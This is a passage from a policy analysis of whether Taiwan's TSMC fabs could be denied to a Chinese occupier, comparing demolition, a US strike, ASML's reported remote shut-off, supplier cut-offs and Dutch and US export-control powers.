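An order from Taipei would avoid the problem of attacking a partner, because Taiwan's government would be acting on its own soil and could claim the authority to do so, at least in an emergency. But the government would be destroying the livelihoods of its own people, many of whom would have to keep living there after a defeat.

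### When would anyone be sure enough?

Whoever held the power to wreck the fabs would have to decide before knowing how the war would end. Let p be the chance that China ends up holding the fabs if nobody wrecks them. Let D be the benefit, to the person deciding, of keeping the fabs out of Chinese hands in that case. Let L be the loss from wrecking fabs that would otherwise have stayed in friendly hands. Giving the order makes sense only if

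pD > (1 − p)L

or, rearranged, if

p > L / (L + D)

Suppose that for Taiwan L is 90 and D is 10. Its president should then wait until the chance of losing the fabs is above 90%. For an American president who cares more about Chinese computing power, L might be 60 and D 40, which lowers the threshold to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is realistic, and it is one reason an ally might want to act while Taipei was still refusing.

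D could even be negative for Taiwan, because people would still need work after a conquest and a chip industry that kept running would support some of them. If D is negative, no level of certainty would justify the order once the invasion had begun, and the threat would make sense only as a deterrent. This is the most extreme form of the credibility problem described in the first section.

Waiting for certainty also makes it less likely that the order will get through. China's military writings emphasise surprise. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by Chinese military academics quoted by McKinney and Harris, urges commanders to attack an unprepared enemy and to "paralyze and destroy the enemy's operational system". Communications between Taiwan's president and the armed forces would presumably be among the first targets, so there might be no working line to the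 fabs by the time the president was 90% sure.

But a government that acts early might destroy its fabs over what turns out to be only a military exercise. Chinese forces regularly exercise around Taiwan, and an exercise can look much like the start of an attack. China escalated one such exercise on 23 May 2024, three days after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024).

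A blockade might never produce a clear moment to order the fabs destroyed. China could begin by having its coast guard inspect a few ships, then turn some back, then stop fuel deliveries. The fabs might close for lack of electricity but still be usable later. Wrecking them in the first week would destroy something Taiwan was trying to save, and even in the tenth week the blockade might still fail. The siege could also end in a negotiated surrender, in which a government bargaining for its people's safety would have good reason to offer the fabs intact.

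The automatic mechanism McKinney and Harris suggest would remove the hesitation, but it would need a rule for recognising an invasion. One possible rule is to act when the site loses contact with the government, though cables also fail for ordinary reasons. An earthquake off southern Taiwan in December 2006 broke several undersea cables at once, and repairs took weeks. Giving local commanders permission to act if they lost contact would leave the decision to a person, but one who might know very little about what was happening elsewhere.

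Even a small error rate would matter because the mechanism would have to stay ready for decades. If it had a 1% chance each year of going off by mistake, the chance of an accident over 20 years would be about 18%. At 0.1% a year it would be about 2%, which is still a lot when a mistake would destroy the island's most important industry in peacetime. Requiring several separate confirmations would make the mechanism safer but give an invader more ways to stop it.

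### What happened when armies tried it

Demolition can have uneven results even with trained engineers and plenty of warning, as it did at oil installations in the Dutch East Indies in early 1942. On Tarakan, an island off Borneo, the Dutch set the wells and storage tanks on fire just before Japanese troops landed in January. The Japanese then sent two captured Dutch officers to Balikpapan, the next oil port, to warn that Japan would kill the Dutch there if anyone damaged the installations. The demolition teams went ahead anyway. A month after taking the town, Japanese troops killed about 80 Dutch prisoners and civilians.

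Japanese paratroopers landed beside the two large refineries at Palembang in Sumatra on 14 February. Surprise allowed them to capture one refinery before the defenders could seriously damage it, but the Dutch wrecked much of the other.

The demolitions cut production sharply, but not for long. By postwar American estimates, the region produced about 65 million barrels in 1940, 26 million in 1942 and 50 million in 1943. American submarines later did more than the demolitions to keep the oil from Japan, by sinking the tankers that carried it.

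Japan's leaders had also expected the demolitions. Before they decided on war in 1941, their planners forecast only about 300,000 kilolitres of oil from the Indies in the first year, rising to 4.5 million in the third. In the earlier model's terms, they already put q close to 1 for the first few months and much lower for the third year, and they attacked because they were prepared to wait. A threat against the fabs that would only delay production might not deter China for the same reason.

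The comparison is less discouraging in one respect, because China would find a thoroughly wrecked leading-edge fab much harder to restore than a burnt oil well. Japan could rebuild with its own drillers, refinery engineers and equipment, but China cannot yet make a production EUV machine.

Germany in 1945 shows that people may not obey an order to destroy their own country's industry. On 19 March Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of German industry, transport and supplies so that the Allies could not use them. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, obstructed the order. So did many officers, local officials and factory managers, who expected to need the plants after the war. Speer later exaggerated his own role, but much of German industry survived the order, even though Hitler was still having people shot for disobedience.

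Taiwan's engineers would have similar reasons to hesitate. They are civilians who have spent their careers keeping their machines running, and after the killings at Balikpapan, nobody could assure them that an occupier would treat saboteurs leniently. Soldiers might be more willing to carry out the order, but they would still need to reach the sites and hold them long enough to do so. Two cases can't establish how often demolition plans fail, but they suggest that Beijing would have good reason to expect some plants to survive one.

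### What is known about ASML's remote shut-off

Remote disabling would avoid much of this, because it would not require demolition teams. The public evidence for it comes mainly from one Bloomberg article of 21 May 2024, which TechCentral carried in full. The article attributed its main claims to anonymous people familiar with the matter:

- ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invades Taiwan.
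- US officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials.
- ASML had reassured Dutch officials, at a meeting about the threat, that it could disable the machines remotely.
- The Netherlands had run simulations of a possible invasion to assess the risks.
- The shut-off applies to EUV machines, and ASML can force it as part of the regular servicing and updates that they need.

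ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not respond.

Later accounts are often more definite than this. McKinney wrote that the Dutch government had "exercised using" the kill switch, but officials can run a tabletop simulation of an invasion without sending a command to any machine. Fortune's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026) described the 2024 report as being about a kill switch that ASML "now places" in its machines. The original sources described a shut-off that ASML could force through its normal servicing and updates, and this need not involve a special device.

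Richard Gordon, a former vice president at the research firm Gartner, gave a more modest explanation in The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024). He said ASML could shut the machines down remotely, the same way it regularly updates software. Andrew Buss of IDC, another research firm, said he would not be surprised if the machines' export licences had required some such function, but he offered no evidence. TNW (2024) pointed out that ASML's website describes software of "millions of lines of code" that controls all its lithography machines, and said it was not unlikely that the code contained a kill switch. The software makes a shut-off plausible, but does not show whether ASML has prepared one.

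The article also quoted Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who had told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave TSMC's factory "non-operable". He said this was because TSMC's fabs depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States, although in a report about a kill switch his words sound like a hint that one existed. His explanation was close to the point Taiwan's security chief made that autumn about the golden hen.

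Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, came closest to officially confirming the report. When a legislator asked him about it, he replied, "According to today's smart chip manufacturing technology, it can be done," and explained that any machine linked online could be controlled remotely, and therefore stopped. He was speaking about networked machines in general. In Bloomberg's account, he did not claim to know of an arrangement between ASML and TSMC, or promise that anyone would use one.

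ASML declined to discuss a kill switch with The Register or TNW, but confirmed to The Register that its equipment needs a great deal of maintenance. It said more about monitoring in 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told its executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied this, and the US government has published no evidence for it. TechSpot reported that the company circulated a document in Washington saying it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines.

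This is useful evidence that ASML monitors its machines closely, but not that it can control them. A company can notice that a machine has gone offline without being able to do anything about it, and it can probably do less once the connection is lost.

Neither ASML nor TSMC appears to have publicly confirmed the shut-off since 2024. It is unclear whether anyone has tested it on a working machine, whether it would only stop the machine or erase something the machine needs, and who could order it. Under some service contracts, customers do part of the routine maintenance and can access their machines' systems. TSMC's engineers might therefore be able to disable the machines from inside the fab, or to block a command from the Netherlands.

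### Could the command get through?

A remote command needs a working connection between ASML and each machine. McKinney, who otherwise favours the idea, thinks China could break that connection. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the global internet, and by his account Chinese ships have already cut, supposedly by accident, the two that serve Matsu, Taiwanese islands close to the mainland. He expects that cutting the main cables before an invasion, together with cyberattacks and jamming, would make it hard to send the command.

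Satellites could carry it instead, but when McKinney wrote in December 2024, Taiwan was relying on OneWeb, a satellite network owned by the French company Eutelsat. OneWeb satellites cannot pass messages to each other, so each one has to be in contact with the user and a ground station at the same time, which he says makes the connection easier to jam. SpaceX's Starlink and Amazon's Project Kuiper (since renamed Amazon Leo) can relay messages between satellites, so the ground station can be much further away. He urged Taiwan to get access to one of these two networks soon.

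The command might be very short, so satellite capacity may matter less than the last part of the route, from a satellite terminal through TSMC's network to a machine that still has power. An attack could knock out the terminal, the network or the power, and TSMC might itself disconnect the fab from the internet to protect it from Chinese hackers.

Cutting the cables would also give away China's intentions. Ships would need some time to cut all fifteen, and ASML could send the command while some cables still worked. But it would have to decide within hours, on evidence that might also fit an earthquake, sabotage short of war or a blockade. If ASML waited for proof of an invasion, it might no longer be able to send the command.

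ASML could instead design a machine to stop unless it regularly received permission to continue. Cutting the cables would then disable the fabs, but so would a long cable failure in peacetime, a dispute between TSMC and ASML, or a hacker who blocked the permission. TSMC would have good reason to refuse such a machine, and there is no public evidence that ASML has built one.

Any remote shut-off is also a security risk. Someone who stole access to it could stop most of the world's leading-edge production without using force. A Chinese government trying to pressure Taiwan might find that more useful than an invasion.

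### Could an occupier switch the machines back on?

A machine that ASML switched off would remain physically intact. McKinney calls this a "soft kill" and considers it cleaner than demolition, partly because it could happen almost simultaneously at every site and would avoid accidental triggering. ASML could also send the command by mistake, however, so the real advantage is that the mistake might be reversible. TSMC would lose the wafers in the machines and perhaps weeks of production, but it would keep the machines. L in the inequality above would therefore be much smaller, and whoever held the switch could justify acting on weaker evidence.

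That advantage disappears if the occupier can also reverse the shut-off. Nobody with direct knowledge has publicly explained whether only ASML could restore the machine. If the shut-off only sent a stop command, local engineers might find a way around it. If it erased essential software and settings, they would need copies or have to write replacements. In either case, they would have the hardware and could take as long as they liked.

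Gilli and colleagues examine how much China could learn from an EUV machine that reached the mainland. They conclude that physical access could speed up work on individual components and reveal some of ASML's design choices, but would not give China the experience of making the whole system work together, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the machine at a competitive standard. They also cite a Reuters report from December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype EUV machine, partly by studying older ASML machines.

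Gilli and colleagues write mainly about copying a machine, which is considerably harder than restarting a complete one that was working the day before. An occupier of TSMC's fabs would have dozens of such machines, the buildings designed for them and perhaps some of the people who ran them. The obstacles they describe would still apply to keeping the machines running, but give less reason to think that nobody could restart them.

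Machines that never ran again would still be worth studying. Gordon told The Register that a kill switch would not prevent reverse engineering, which is why people also talk about physically disabling the equipment. McKinney's "soft kill" therefore falls short of his own standard of no working fabs, ever, unless ASML can make the damage permanent. If it can, the soft kill would be much less safe in a false alarm.

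### The options compared

| | Demolition ordered by Taipei | American strike | Remote disabling by ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, if teams are ready and Taiwan still holds the sites | Hours or days, and still possible after China has captured the sites | Possibly minutes once the command reaches the machines |
| Reversibility | Years for a Taiwan that survives; an occupier could not buy new EUV machines | The same, with more risk to people and buildings | Probably much easier for ASML; unknown for an occupier |
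| Communications | Contact between Taiwan's leaders and each site | US military communications, but no link to the fabs | A working link to every machine |
| Who must agree | Taiwan's president, commanders and probably some TSMC staff | The US president and armed forces; they could act without Taipei | ASML, almost certainly the Dutch government, and perhaps TSMC |

Having more than one option raises the chance that at least one works, but not by enough to deter the attack in the example. The earlier figures for Taiwanese demolition were a 0.8 chance that the means work and a 0.1 chance that Taiwan goes ahead, which give 0.08 overall. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of successful remote disabling at 0.3. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − (0.92 × 0.7), or about 0.36. That would raise Beijing's estimate of q from 0.5 to 0.68, still below the 0.83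 needed for deterrence. The true gain would probably be smaller, because a surprise attack that cut communications would hinder both options at once.

Gordon wondered whether the remote shut-off was needed. He told The Register that it would be difficult to run the machines for long without ASML's on-site support, "so why bother disabling it?" If he is right, it matters much less whether a shut-off order arrives in time.

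## How long would the fabs run without ASML's servicing?

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in a 2022 interview about an invasion that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Van Gerven's *TSMC chairman* reports that Liu thought an occupier would lack outside support, including chemicals, materials, spare parts and software diagnosis.

Liu knew the fabs as well as anyone, but he had good reason to discourage an invasion, and he gave no timescale. His description would fit a fab that stops within days or one that declines over three years, and Beijing would value the two very differently. Only ASML and TSMC have the data to tell which is closer to the truth, but public documents show which parts would fail first and roughly how fast.

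### What wears out in the light source

ASML makes 13.5-nanometre light from plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, because neither lamps nor lasers can produce that light directly. Inside each EUV machine, a droplet generator melts tin and fires it across a chamber in droplets about a third as wide as a human hair. Machines in 2021 fired about 50,000 droplets a second. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice, with a weak pulse that flattens it and then a strong one that turns it into plasma. The plasma gives off EUV light in all directions. The collector, a bowl-shaped mirror 650 millimetres across, gathers part of this light and sends it into the rest of the machine. Fomenkov's *Light sources for EUV lithography* describes a design in which the laser's amplifiers stand on the floor below the machine.

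The tin that produces the EUV light also does much of the damage. According to *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces* (2020), a layer of tin only a few nanometres thick makes the part of the collector it covers reflect almost nothing. Hydrogen gas flowing through the chamber carries away some of the debris, but it also absorbs EUV light, so the pressure has to stay low. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) describes this protection as only partly effective. Tin also builds up on the chamber walls and can drip onto the collector, which therefore needs periodic cleaning.

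Droplet generators lasted about 100 hours in 2014 and more than 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous running, by 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019). A later ASML talk, summarised in Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, put the collector's loss at 10% after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days. With ASML's full support, machines in customers' fabs were available between 75% and 95% of the time.

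ASML has since automated the tin supply and made the source easier to take apart, so today's machines may well run longer between stops. But its newest sources are about twice as powerful as those of 2021, and it plans to reach 1,000 watts by 2030 by firing even more tin droplets. That will create more debris to remove, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*.

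A worn-out droplet generator stops a machine because it leaves it without light, but a dirty collector only slows it down. If a collector lost 10% of its remaining reflectivity every 46 days and nobody cleaned or replaced it, it would reflect about 43% as much light after a year of continuous running. Each exposure would take longer and the machine would print fewer wafers, but an occupier might accept that.

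### Mirrors, stages and software

After the collector, the light bounces off several more mirrors and the mask, the plate that carries the chip's pattern, before reaching the wafer. Glass lenses would absorb EUV light, so the machines use mirrors, but even the best mirror absorbs about 30% of it. Ten reflections leave less than 3% of the light (0.7¹⁰), so slight contamination on every surface adds up to a large loss.

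The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. According to *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, a comparison of ASML's supply chain with China's by the software vendor LightSource, Zeiss sells its EUV optics only to ASML. Most of these mirrors sit well away from the tin and should last for years, but an occupier who damaged one could not buy a replacement.

The mask and the wafer ride on two stages, which float on magnets and move in step during each exposure. The stages wear slowly because hardly any of their surfaces rub together. Their motors, cables and sensors can still fail, and engineers have to realign the machine after a major repair. The model described in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* also measures every wafer and adjusts its optics and stages to match, so it needs accurate sensors and good calibration as much as working motors.

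Software doesn't wear out, so unless ASML had disabled the machine remotely, the machine could in principle keep running its last software version for years. But nobody at ASML would diagnose new faults or fix bugs, and it is not public whether any of the software needs a licence that would expire.

Vacuum pumps and gas-handling equipment on the floor below need upkeep too. Silicon Semiconductor, a trade magazine, describes a monitoring system meant to predict their failures early enough to order parts that take a long time to arrive. An occupier with such a system might still have no supplier willing to sell it the parts.

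### The parts and people already in Taiwan

ASML's *Customer support* says that the company stores parts close to customers' machines and meets more than 99% of requests within 24 hours, because a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute. Taiwan must therefore hold a substantial stock, which an invader who moved quickly could capture. But a warehouse with reliable next-day resupply does not need to hold a year's worth of parts. How much ASML and TSMC keep on the island is not public.

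Some of the people who know how to maintain ASML's machines are also in Taiwan. ASML runs a training centre in Taoyuan, near Taipei, where customers' engineers learn to troubleshoot and maintain the machines. It also employs several thousand people in Taiwan, many of them Taiwanese. If ASML withdrew its servicing, shipments and help from head office would end at once, but many of these people would still be on the island, and an occupier could offer them money or threaten their families to keep the machines running.

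TSMC's engineers are also very good at restarting machines. After the April 2024 Hualien earthquake, the strongest in Taiwan for 25 years, the company had more than 70% of its fab equipment running again within ten hours and reported no damage to its EUV machines. But it had its suppliers' help, and little of its most important equipment had broken.

The rarest faults would be the hardest to fix locally, and one could leave a machine idle even if local engineers could handle everything else. The German company TRUMPF makes the laser that hits the tin, and it trains ASML's staff to do more than 95% of the laser's service work. For the rest, ASML relies on TRUMPF's own experts, who promise telephone support within 30 minutes. If a laser needed 20 service actions a year and each had a 5% chance of requiring TRUMPF, the chance of getting through the year without needing TRUMPF would be about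 36%.

Long stoppages already happen in peacetime when the right part or tool is missing. *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022) describes how ASML changed its planning of stocks of both and cut the number of extremely long stoppages by 20%. The estimated benefit to the chip industry was €1.5 billion a year. If better planning alone was worth that much, ending the supply of parts and tools would do far more damage.

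### The other suppliers

David Sacks argues that the United States does not need to destroy the fabs because it could forbid equipment makers to support them. He says an occupier would then be unable to maintain the machines it had captured, let alone keep up with competitors. His argument depends mainly on American companies rather than ASML. Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that deposit and etch the thin layers of a chip, and KLA makes the machines that find defects a few nanometres wide.

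The effect on a fab would depend on which of these machines failed. A fab with no working etching machines produces nothing, while one whose inspection machines have drifted out of adjustment keeps producing, but the share of chips that work may fall for months before its engineers can tell why. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film, or photoresist, and develop it after an EUV exposure.

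Photoresist might run out sooner than any spare part. Japanese companies, chiefly JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm, make most of the world's supply and almost all of the kind that EUV needs. It usually keeps for only months, even in cold storage, and unlike spare parts, it can't be salvaged from old machines. Substitutes are risky, since even a substandard batch from a regular supplier can ruin wafers. TSMC unknowingly used such a batch in January 2019 and lost about $550 million in revenue that quarter.

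Pham and Scholten may overstate the case when they argue that losing any one of these suppliers would break TSMC's supply chain. In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened its controls on exports of EUV photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. Samsung kept its lines running, reportedly with photoresist that a JSR joint venture made in Belgium. Fewer countries would be willing to supply an occupier of Taiwan, but photoresist comes in bottles, which are much easier to smuggle than a 180-tonne machine. Chinese companies also make photoresist for older processes and are working on better grades.

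Electricity would matter most at the beginning. TSMC uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's power, and a single EUV machine draws more than a megawatt. Losing power for a few minutes can spoil the wafers in process, and after a longer cut staff have to restore the vacuum, temperature and alignment of hundreds of machines. But if China won the war, it could ship in fuel and repair the grid, so a shortage that closed every fab in the first month might be over by the second year.

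Staff are harder to replace. Running a 3-nanometre process takes thousands of people who know how that process goes wrong. Some would have left or died, and others might deliberately work slowly, which is hard to detect in a plant where faults occur every day. China could send engineers from SMIC, but none of them has run an EUV production line in China. Many Taiwanese engineers would probably have to keep working to support their families.

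### An example of decay

Suppose that an occupier restarts a fab after the fighting and that 5% of its remaining EUV machines fail beyond repair each month. This rate is illustrative and does not come from ASML or TSMC. The share still running after t months would be 0.95 to the power t, which falls to half after about 13 or 14 months.

Stripping broken machines for parts slows the losses. If each machine the engineers give up on supplies enough parts to save one other, the monthly loss falls from 5% to 2.5%, and half the machines are still running after about 27 months.

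| Months after the restart | Share running at 5% lost a month | Share running at 2.5% lost a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 86% |
| 12 | 54% | 74% |
| 24 | 29% | 54% |
| 36 | 16% | 40% |
| 60 | 5% | 22% |

If output falls 5% a month, the machines will produce the equivalent of about 20 months of full production in total, or 40 months if it falls 2.5% a month. If someone wrecked the machines before China captured the fab, the fab would produce nothing until China could replace them.

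Iran's F-14 fighters show how long stripping some machines for parts can help keep others running. The United States had delivered 79 before the 1979 revolution ended American support. Iran kept a shrinking number flying for more than 40 years by dismantling some aircraft for parts, smuggling in other parts and making its own. But a lithography machine has to run most of the day to be worth having, whereas a fighter can be useful if it flies a few hours a month.

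Stripping also works only if machines fail for different reasons. All the machines wear out droplet generators at a similar rate, so they would run out of them at about the same time. If each generator lasted 1,000 hours, a fab with 18 EUV machines, each with a new generator, and 36 spares would have 54,000 machine-hours of light. Running all 18 machines would use that up in about four months, while running only nine would make it last about eight. Production would then stop abruptly instead of declining gradually, and how long the fab could run would depend heavily on whether local engineers could refurbish used generators.

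Output also depends on whichever type of machine is in shortest supply. If the fab lost 10% of its inspection or etching machines each month and had none to spare, its output would have fallen to about a quarter of the original level while half of its EUV machines were still working.

Real data could replace each of these assumptions. The most useful data would be each part's failure rate, the stock of spares in Taiwan, the share of repairs TSMC's engineers complete without help, and how long a machine stays accurate without ASML's calibration. Governments planning a cut-off could ask the companies for those figures. China's planners would have to estimate them and might guess too high.

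How long the fabs could run also depends on how many machines they start with. Tom's Hardware's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply* gives ASML's 2022 estimate that a modern fab for processors needs 9 to 18 EUV machines, depending on its size. If half of the world's 314 working machines are in Taiwan, as the previous section supposed, and all of them survived the war, losing 5% a month would leave about 25 after three years. Those would support only a small fraction of TSMC's business, but they would be enough for at least one leading-edge fab, and China has none today.

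### What happened when suppliers left Chinese fabs

The United States tried something close to Sacks's remedy in October 2022. New rules barred American companies and citizens from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and within days Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA began pulling engineers out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory. YMTC's expansion slowed, and it reportedly cut a tenth of its staff, but its existing lines kept running. It bought more Chinese equipment and later sold denser memory chips than it had made before the engineers left.

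In November 2026, while Congress was considering a bill to stop ASML servicing many of its DUV machines in China, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, shared a stage with an American under secretary of state. According to the Chinese news site Guancha's *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (2026), he guaranteed at the event that if ASML left, someone else would at once begin servicing the machines under another brand. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, and that the Chinese fabs using their machines were still running normally without the manufacturer's servicing.

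Fouquet has a strong interest in saying so. China brought in 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to *ASML CEO当众泼冷水：就算撤走DUV工程师，中国晶圆厂照样转* (2026), a report on the same dispute by the Chinese technology site 快科技. A servicing ban would cost the company a steady part of that revenue. He also didn't name the peers or the fabs, and fabs that are "running normally" could still be producing a smaller share of good chips. But YMTC's experience fits his account and is evidence against Sacks's claim that an occupier could not maintain existing equipment without American suppliers.

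YMTC's experience is weaker evidence about Taiwan. The company lost its American engineers but could still buy from Japan and Europe, and it got through the first year with supplies it had already bought. American rules also let many older Chinese fabs keep buying parts, some of which could reach restricted fabs. An occupied TSMC might lose every foreign supplier in the same week, during a war.

No EUV machine has gone through such a test either. Chinese fabs have used DUV machines for decades, and in 快科技's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), Fouquet puts ASML's share of the Chinese market at close to 100% over nearly 30 years. China therefore has many people who know those machines, and there is a large worldwide trade in used ones and their parts. By contrast, only a few hundred EUV machines exist, and every owner outside Taiwan would keep its spare parts for itself.

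### How far China got with DUV

McKinney's main evidence that an occupier would cope is Chinese engineers' work with DUV. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. In December 2025 TechInsights found a chip made with a newer SMIC process in another Huawei phone, though that process still packed transistors less densely than TSMC's 5-nanometre process, then five years old.

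Chinese chipmakers probably cannot advance much further with older machines. Liu (2026) argues in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that their progress is limited without EUV and with access to DUV tightening.

The Huawei chips are good evidence that Chinese engineers can work around a missing machine, but they show much less about whether those engineers could maintain a machine without its maker, which is the question McKinney uses them to answer. SMIC found a new way to use machines that ASML was still mostly servicing. In 2024 Washington was pressing for limits on that servicing. Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* reports that ASML's outgoing chief executive, Peter Wennink, told Reuters the limits would affect only a few Chinese fabs. A general servicing ban was still under discussion in November 2026.

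### China's own machines

Chinese companies could eventually supply what ASML had withdrawn, and they have begun to do so for DUV. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has started producing its own immersion machines, the most capable type of DUV, which print through a thin layer of water. The November report by 快科技 identifies the maker as Shanghai Micro Electronics and says the machine is for 28-nanometre processes. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese lithography production at only five machines a year, against 130 for ASML, although Chinese makers of etching and deposition equipment have advanced much faster.

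China is much further behind on EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype built with the help of former ASML engineers had been ready in a Shenzhen laboratory since early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had made no working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026, James still described the prototype as having made no chips.

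In a separate effort, the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source in October 2026. It says that 90% of the source's parts are Chinese. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that mass production is three to five years away, and names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. If speed were proportional to power, a machine with a 15-watt source would print seven or eight an hour.

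Those dates describe when China might build complete machines or light sources of its own. Keeping captured machines running would require only replacements for the parts that fail. The light source wears out fastest, and several Chinese groups are already working on one. A 15-watt source could not simply replace the one in an ASML machine, but a company that can build any tin-droplet source knows a good deal about making droplet generators. Captured machines would give it working examples to copy and somewhere to test the copies. Mirrors would be harder to make, since Zeiss and ASML spent decades developing them, but they are also among the parts an occupier would need to replace least often.

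### Is a cut-off enough?

Sacks and McKinney both expect that an occupier would struggle to run the fabs at first. Unlike Sacks, McKinney expects Chinese engineers to find a "good enough" solution eventually.

Sacks is right about TSMC as a business. TSMC makes money by introducing a new process every two or three years and by making millions of nearly perfect chips on schedule for customers who could go elsewhere. An occupier without new EUV machines, fresh photoresist or foreign customers could not do that. Even well-run old lines would fall behind the frontier within a few years. If Beijing wants TSMC's income and position in world trade, a complete cut-off would destroy most of what it wants.

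The case is weaker if Beijing wants the chips for itself. Suppose an occupier kept one small line running at 5,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 of the largest AI processors, and half of the processors worked. The line would produce 150,000 working processors a month, enough for 75,000 AI accelerators that use two each. The occupier would also need memory and advanced packaging. The costs might ruin a commercial company, but a government that could not get such chips any other way might accept them. American officials who worry about China's computing power therefore have more reason to doubt the value of a cut-off than those who worry about Chinese competition with TSMC.

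But McKinney doesn't say how long the engineers would need. If most captured machines failed within 18 months and Chinese replacement parts took five years, there would be almost nothing left to repair when the parts arrived. If careful rationing kept a third of the machines running for five years, the parts might arrive in time. Either outcome is possible in the decay example, depending on whether stripping machines for parts works and how quickly the droplet generators run out. Nobody has published evidence that would settle the question, and a Chinese planner would be just as unsure.

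Each year China works on its own EUV source shortens the time that captured machines would have to keep running, which makes a cut-off less threatening. But the same progress reduces F, the value of capturing the fabs, because China would need them less if it could make its own leading-edge chips. A cut-off would probably deter China least when it can make spare parts for an EUV machine but not yet the whole machine.

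In the first section's example, Beijing attacked if it thought the chance that the fabs would stop, q, was below 0.83. If it thinks that after a cut-off the chance of the fabs being idle would be 0.9 at one year but only 0.6 at ten, the cut-off would deter a leadership that wanted chips soon but not one prepared to wait ten years.

Those probabilities assume that the suppliers stay away. Demolition takes one decision, but several companies and at least three governments would have to decide every month to continue a cut-off. Meanwhile, those governments' own industries would be short of chips, and China could offer to sell them some as soon as the engineers came back.

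## Would the Netherlands cut off servicing, and could Washington do it alone?

To support an EUV machine in Taiwan, ASML needs licences to send parts and software from the Netherlands, and the parts it makes in California fall under American export law wherever they go. The Dutch or American government could therefore stop much of the servicing, even if ASML wanted to continue. Neither has publicly promised to do so if China captures a fab, so the best evidence of how they might behave is their 2026 dispute over servicing in China.

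### What The Hague can stop

The European Union's dual-use regulation controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. It covers lithography machines with a light source below 193 nanometres, which includes every EUV machine, and their specially designed components and software. National governments issue the licences, so ASML applies to the Dutch government. A general licence covers exports to a few close partners, such as the United States and Japan, but not to Taiwan. ASML therefore already needs the Dutch government's approval for much of what it sends to TSMC for its EUV machines.

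ASML's DUV machines were not on that list because of how the regulation calculates the smallest pattern a machine can print. It covers them only if the result is 45 nanometres or less. The formula multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For ASML's immersion machines, this gives 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or about 50 nanometres.

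The Netherlands closed this gap with its own rule, as EU law lets member states control additional goods for public security reasons. Since September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion machines. The government added two older models in September 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Spare parts and software updates for controlled machines can also need licences, which gives the government influence over servicing as well as sales. China was plainly the reason for the rule, although the rule doesn't single it out.

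Dutch ministers have used these powers before, usually under American pressure. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes how they blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute in 2019. Around the end of 2023, they partly revoked a licence for ASML to ship DUV machines to Chinese customers. They could revoke the licences for Taiwan in the same way, without a vote in parliament or the agreement of other EU countries.

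Their power over service engineers is weaker. The dual-use regulation covers repairs and other technical assistance only if the work serves certain military purposes and the provider is based in the EU or working from it. An engineer at ASML's Taiwanese subsidiary who takes a part from a warehouse in Taiwan and fits it in Hsinchu is not exporting anything. EU sanctions could ban services more broadly, but they need the consent of all 27 governments and usually don't directly bind subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

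### What Washington can stop

American export law still applies to American-made goods when they are in a Dutch warehouse or a Taiwanese fab. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, a San Diego company that makes light sources, and its business there now develops and builds equipment for the EUV source, including droplet generators. Droplet generators are among the parts that wear out fastest. Washington could therefore cut off the parts a captured fab would probably need first, even if the Dutch did nothing.

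Washington can also restrict machines built abroad. American rules on exports to China normally cover a foreign product if American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The Foreign Direct Product Rule also covers foreign products made with American software or technology, even if they contain no American parts. In 2020 the Commerce Department used it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. When the department wrote a version for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. Removing that exemption would take a new regulation but not an act of Congress.

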